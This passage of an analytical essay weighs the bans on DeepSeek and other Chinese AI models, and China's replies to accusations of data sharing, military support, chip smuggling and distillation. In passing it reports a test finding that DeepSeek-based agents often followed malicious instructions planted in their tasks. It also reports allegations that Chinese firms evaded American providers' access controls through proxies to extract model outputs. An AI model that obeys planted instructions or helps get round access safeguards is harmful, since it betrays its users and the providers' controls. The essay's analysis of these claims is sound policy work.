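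The jurisdiction argument is much weaker for open weights. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. An agency running that model on its own computers would send no data to Hangzhou, yet the wording of the DHS order appears to cover it. By contrast, the Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning exempted DeepSeek's open-source models if users ran them locally without contact with the company's servers.

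DHS therefore needs a different reason for banning local copies, and of the threats it lists, only malware and vulnerabilities apply to them. It gives no example of malware in the weights, but there is better evidence of vulnerability. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found that AI agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That is a sound reason to keep such an agent away from government email, wherever it runs, but it is a reason to test models and would apply equally to an American model that performed as badly.

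### Is security a pretext?

The reasons governments have published for the bans include no proof that the Chinese state obtained a DeepSeek user's data. The American council can consider secret information, so DHS may know more than it has published, but outsiders cannot give weight to evidence they have not seen. One cybersecurity expert, quoted by Farrell, said DeepSeek's privacy policy was not "worth the paper it is written on", but that judgement about whether to trust the company is not evidence of what it has done.

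The security concern could be valid even without proof. A government choosing software for its own staff is a customer, and may reject a product over a risk that has not yet materialised. Waiting for proof would be especially unwise here, because a Chinese agency that obtained the data lawfully would have good reason to keep that secret. The standard should be higher when a government restricts what the public may use, and for those restrictions the regulators in Italy, South Korea and Berlin relied on privacy law. They are the most independent judges in this dispute, and none reported finding espionage.

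The limited scope of the DHS order also counts against the idea that it is disguised protectionism, because it leaves open the private market, where Chinese models do well. Every week since 8 February 2026, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens (units of text that models process) that US companies use through OpenRouter, a platform offering many developers' models, according to CNBC figures that Zhang cites. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Zhang interviewed, expected the order to have little effect on worldwide use of Chinese open models. He also argued that procurement bans are meant to raise costs and political risks for American firms that use these models. This is plausible for government contractors, who may drop DeepSeek altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of a product.

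Washington's handling of another list gives Beijing better support. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, while it tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved the additions the year before, according to Aaj News' version of the report, *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). The Miami Herald's version adds that the Commerce Department did not directly explain why it had added no company to the list since October 2025. Washington was evidently putting off action on what its own officials had called security risks for the sake of trade diplomacy. But this delayed a restriction on DeepSeek, and a government looking for any excuse to suppress the company would have gone ahead with the listing.

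Washington's treatment of the American developer Anthropic in 2026 also offers evidence for both sides. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised federal contractors to plan for a possible formal exclusion order against the company. The case shows that being American does not protect a developer. But the dispute was over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models, so it also suggests that officials will invoke supply chain security in disputes that have little to do with spying or hidden flaws.

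### Beijing's own restrictions

The conclusion that the bans politicise trade is therefore too sweeping. It fits a bill against all Chinese models fairly well but hardly applies to Italy's privacy order. The DHS order falls in between, because the case for banning the hosted service is reasonable but the case for banning every product built on the weights is weak.

China also restricts foreign technology on security grounds. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The regulator said a review had found serious security problems, but it did not publish the technical findings. Beijing's charge that the DeepSeek bans overstretch national security could be made at least as easily against the Micron decision, which affected a wider range of buyers than a ban on officials' devices.

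China blocks ChatGPT for ordinary users as well, which goes further than any foreign measure against DeepSeek described here. ABC News reported that in the week before Mao objected to the DHS order, Beijing proposed its own restrictions on exporting certain advanced AI models.

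## The replies to claims of espionage, military help and copied models

Most of the bans on DeepSeek rest on what Chinese law could require the company to do. American officials have also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of specific acts. Beijing could deny these one by one, but its replies have rarely been that detailed, and it seems never to have answered one of the best-known accusations.

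### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published "DeepSeek Unmasked", which called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". Many of the report's claims came from work others had already published.

| Claim | Source the committee relied on |
|---|---|
| The app sends Americans' data to China | DeepSeek's own privacy policy |
| The website's login page connects to China Mobile | Feroot Security's research, through press reports |
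| The chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of answers on politically sensitive topics | A blog post by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models |
| DeepSeek very probably distilled American models | A letter from OpenAI, and meetings with unnamed industry leaders |
| DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips | An estimate by SemiAnalysis, an analytics firm |
| Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Chinese corporate filings |
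| Liang studied under a researcher whose work has military uses | An article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank |

The committee itself contributed the filings, the letter and the meetings. It quoted a passage from the letter in which OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had evaded safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, but it kept the full letter and the filings on file. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and would gain from restrictions on it. OpenAI also holds the account records that could show the copying, so it is well placed to know whether it happened, but outsiders cannot easily check its claims.

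The committee's press release went further than its report. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the House Select Committee on China claimed that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". The report itself says that the data goes to China, and concedes that nobody has confirmed how much passes through China Mobile. The report's 85 percent figure covers answers on sensitive topics, but the press release gives it as "more than 85%" of all DeepSeek's responses. That is hardly credible, since people also use the chatbot for code and homework.

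Half of the estimated 60,000 chips were H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules and which Washington restricted only that month. The committee's description of the chips as "currently restricted" is accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim that DeepSeek had smuggled them all.

The embassy and the Foreign Ministry appear not to have published a rebuttal of the report. DeepSeek and the embassy did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal carried as *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*. The Foreign Ministry's transcript of its briefing the next day contains no question about the report, although the ministry may have left one out. Huot-Marchand (2025) wrote on 1 May, in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, that DeepSeek had not responded to requests for comment.

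Beijing had grounds for a rebuttal, starting with the exaggerations in the press release, but its silence is not an admission. The censorship claim would have been the hardest to deny, because China's own rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

### The claim of military help

Two months later, a senior State Department official made a more serious accusation to Reuters, speaking anonymously. The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services, that this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models, and that it would probably continue. The official also said that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to the full story in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The story doesn't mention any documents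 supporting this claim, and no privacy regulator has reported finding such sharing.

The most concrete claim was that DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and of organisations tied to the defence industry. The official also said the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to its request for comment.

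Defence Ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang replied on 26 June 2025, "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side." That is the only sentence Jiang quoted from him in China Daily. It does not mention DeepSeek, the procurement records or the research institutions, and it only implies that the accusation is false. China Daily itself repeated the figure of 150 and noted that Reuters had not verified it.

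Beijing could have replied more specifically that an army can use DeepSeek's open weights without the company's help. A defence contractor can adapt them and sell the result to a military unit. The tender may name DeepSeek even though the company earns nothing from the sale and may not know about it. Help from the company could include having its engineers adapt a model for a unit, signing a support contract or giving early access to unreleased models. A procurement record is therefore strong evidence of help if it lists DeepSeek as the supplier, but weak evidence if it only lists DeepSeek as the software the buyer wants. The Reuters story does not separate the 150 mentions into these two kinds.

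Outside evidence mainly suggests that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA was probably using them for intelligence work. It relied on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool for analysing public information. A contractor could build and sell such a tool with only DeepSeek's published weights.

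In October 2025 Reuters documented about a dozen tenders from that year in which PLA-affiliated organisations mentioned DeepSeek models, according to Taiwan News. This does not necessarily conflict with the official's count, which covered the wider defence industry and may have included several mentions from a single tender.

By then, a State Department spokesperson had repeated the formerly anonymous accusation to Reuters in almost the same words, The Jerusalem Post reported. This made it the department's official position but added no evidence. The Defence Ministry and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions this time, while Alibaba declined to comment on military use of its Qwen models, according to DroneXL (2025).

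### The same charge against Alibaba

In mid-November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, of giving technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, but the newspaper did not specify the capabilities or operations involved, according to Reuters' *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. The memo also accused the company of handing customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records to the Chinese authorities and the PLA. The Financial Times said it could not independently verify any of these claims, according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025).

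Alibaba issued its own response, which DeepSeek has seldom done. It called the claims "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" trying to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China.

The embassy's spokesman, Liu Pengyu, told reporters that Washington had made groundless accusations "without valid evidence". On X, he added that Beijing would never require companies to "collect or provide data located in foreign countries in violation of local laws", the wording the Foreign Ministry had used for Huawei and TikTok. Two days later, Bloomberg asked the ministry about the memo. Mao Ning noted that the company had responded, then used the ministry's wording for DeepSeek, denying that Beijing ever asks companies to "collect or store data against laws" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2025*, 2025).

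Beijing was now using both denials together, but neither covers handing over customer records held in China. Bloomberg had asked Mao about technology support for the military, and a sentence about data collection does not answer that question.

Outside observers also had reasons to doubt the memo. In *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025), Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, took no position on whether the claims were true but asked whether Washington was looking for a reason to act against Chinese providers of open models. Analysts cited in GMT Eight's *White House Memo Links Alibaba to Chinese Military Targeting US* (2025) thought the leak might reflect disagreements inside the administration, an explanation close to Alibaba's own.

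In June 2026 the United States put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. Asked about this, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian again complained about overstretching national security, according to GMT Eight's *The U.S. includes Alibaba, BYD, and others in the "military-related" list* (2026). Beijing also retaliated. On 22 June it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 10 American entities and announced government procurement measures against 46 American companies, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026).

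### Copied models and "self-reliance"

Beijing's longest replies have been to accusations of distillation. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations in February.

Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies ‘exploiting’ AI models*. Liu Pengyu instead opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and said China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. In the sentences AP quoted, Liu did not deny that any copying took place, although China's embassy told Reuters that the allegations were groundless.

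China's Ministry of Commerce offered an actual argument in July, after American officials threatened sanctions. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, its spokesperson pointed out that Chinese companies release their models at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models are ahead in certain capabilities. This counts against the idea that Chinese models are mere copies, since a pure copy should arrive later and perform worse. It does not rule out distillation, because a developer can train on the outputs of an older American model, or use them for only one stage of training.

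The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation in much more detail on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

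The section on DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, which the company kept updating, but they did not say so. The only document they cited in that section is DeepSeek's own technical report, as the source of the training cost they called misleading.

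Beijing did not raise this point. When AFP asked about the advisory on 9 September, Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). That remark is missing from the official transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). In the transcript's English version, she says that AI development in China "comes from greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and urges Washington to "stop leveling false allegations". This is harsher than Global Times' translation, which uses "unfounded". If Mao had not read the reports, she could call the accusations unfounded as a matter of policy, but she was in no position to know that they were false.

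Beijing's claim that China's progress is its own work answers part of the charge, since it contradicts the agencies' claim, quoted by AFP, that distillation forms the core of Chinese companies' strategies. Beijing's claim has some independent support. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that DeepSeek had "demonstrated genuine technological breakthroughs of its own", as quoted by Huot-Marchand. But a company can make real breakthroughs and also train on a competitor's outputs. The state of Chinese science as a whole doesn't show whether DeepSeek's staff used particular accounts to query particular models.

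The Commerce Ministry took a different line on the same day. Its spokesperson called distillation "a common practice through which AI models learn from one another", according to Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry still said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It also complained that some American companies impose unfair terms on users, including broad geographic restrictions, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

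CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed a tension in the July statement, in which the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but a ministry confident that Chinese companies hadn't done it would have less need to argue that it was normal. The ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions also sounds more like a justification for getting round them than a denial that anyone did.

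The ministry's charge of double standards is weak when it says American companies distil Chinese models too, because many of those models have open weights under licences that permit wide reuse, whereas the American companies' terms forbid using their outputs to build competing models. The charge is fairly strong when the comparison is with how American developers obtained their own training data. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that they face growing litigation over material they did not license, and that distillation is not obviously illegal. The agencies say the Chinese companies circumvented access controls, which is a real difference but a narrower one than talk of theft suggests.

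The Next Web also criticized Mao's reply, calling it "a diplomatic answer to a technical document". It pointed out that neither the ministry nor, as far as is publicly known, the companies had rebutted the allegations about individual firms. It was just as wary of American motives, since Chinese models have undercut American ones on price and an official finding of theft helps the American sellers. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, a state university and so not a neutral observer either, go further. They argue that the distillation debate lets Washington extend its domestic policy agenda abroad and prepares the way for controls on models and algorithms.

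Claims of unauthorised distillation will be hard to verify independently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AP that separating it from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

### Staff, investors and chips

Neither Mao nor the Commerce Ministry addressed the agencies' claim that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", although it is the part of the advisory most relevant to the state's role. Public information about state influence inside DeepSeek does not settle whether the claim is true.

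*Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, mentions media reports that several members of DeepSeek's research team had earlier ties to the Chinese military. The House committee makes a similar point about Liang's teacher. Many leading Chinese universities do defence research, so such links are common among engineers there, and a past link does not show that the military directs their work now.

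The committee also cited DeepSeek's ties to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry has called central to building national strategic capabilities. These ties are better evidence of shared interests than of control, because the corporate filings still show Liang in charge. State investors took significant stakes only in 2026, a year or more after the accusations of espionage and military help. Their investment may affect what DeepSeek does next, but it cannot explain what the company did in early 2025.

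The official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Washington has barred from sale to China since 2022, and had tried to evade the controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of a rival company had claimed. But Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips.

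Singapore has charged three men with fraud. Reuters reported that local media linked the case to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, and the House committee presented that link as fact. Proof of smuggling would not establish that the state was involved, since a private company that cannot buy the best chips has its own reasons to smuggle them. The committee wrote that Chinese companies evade the controls "often with state backing", but it gave no evidence that the state backed DeepSeek's purchases.
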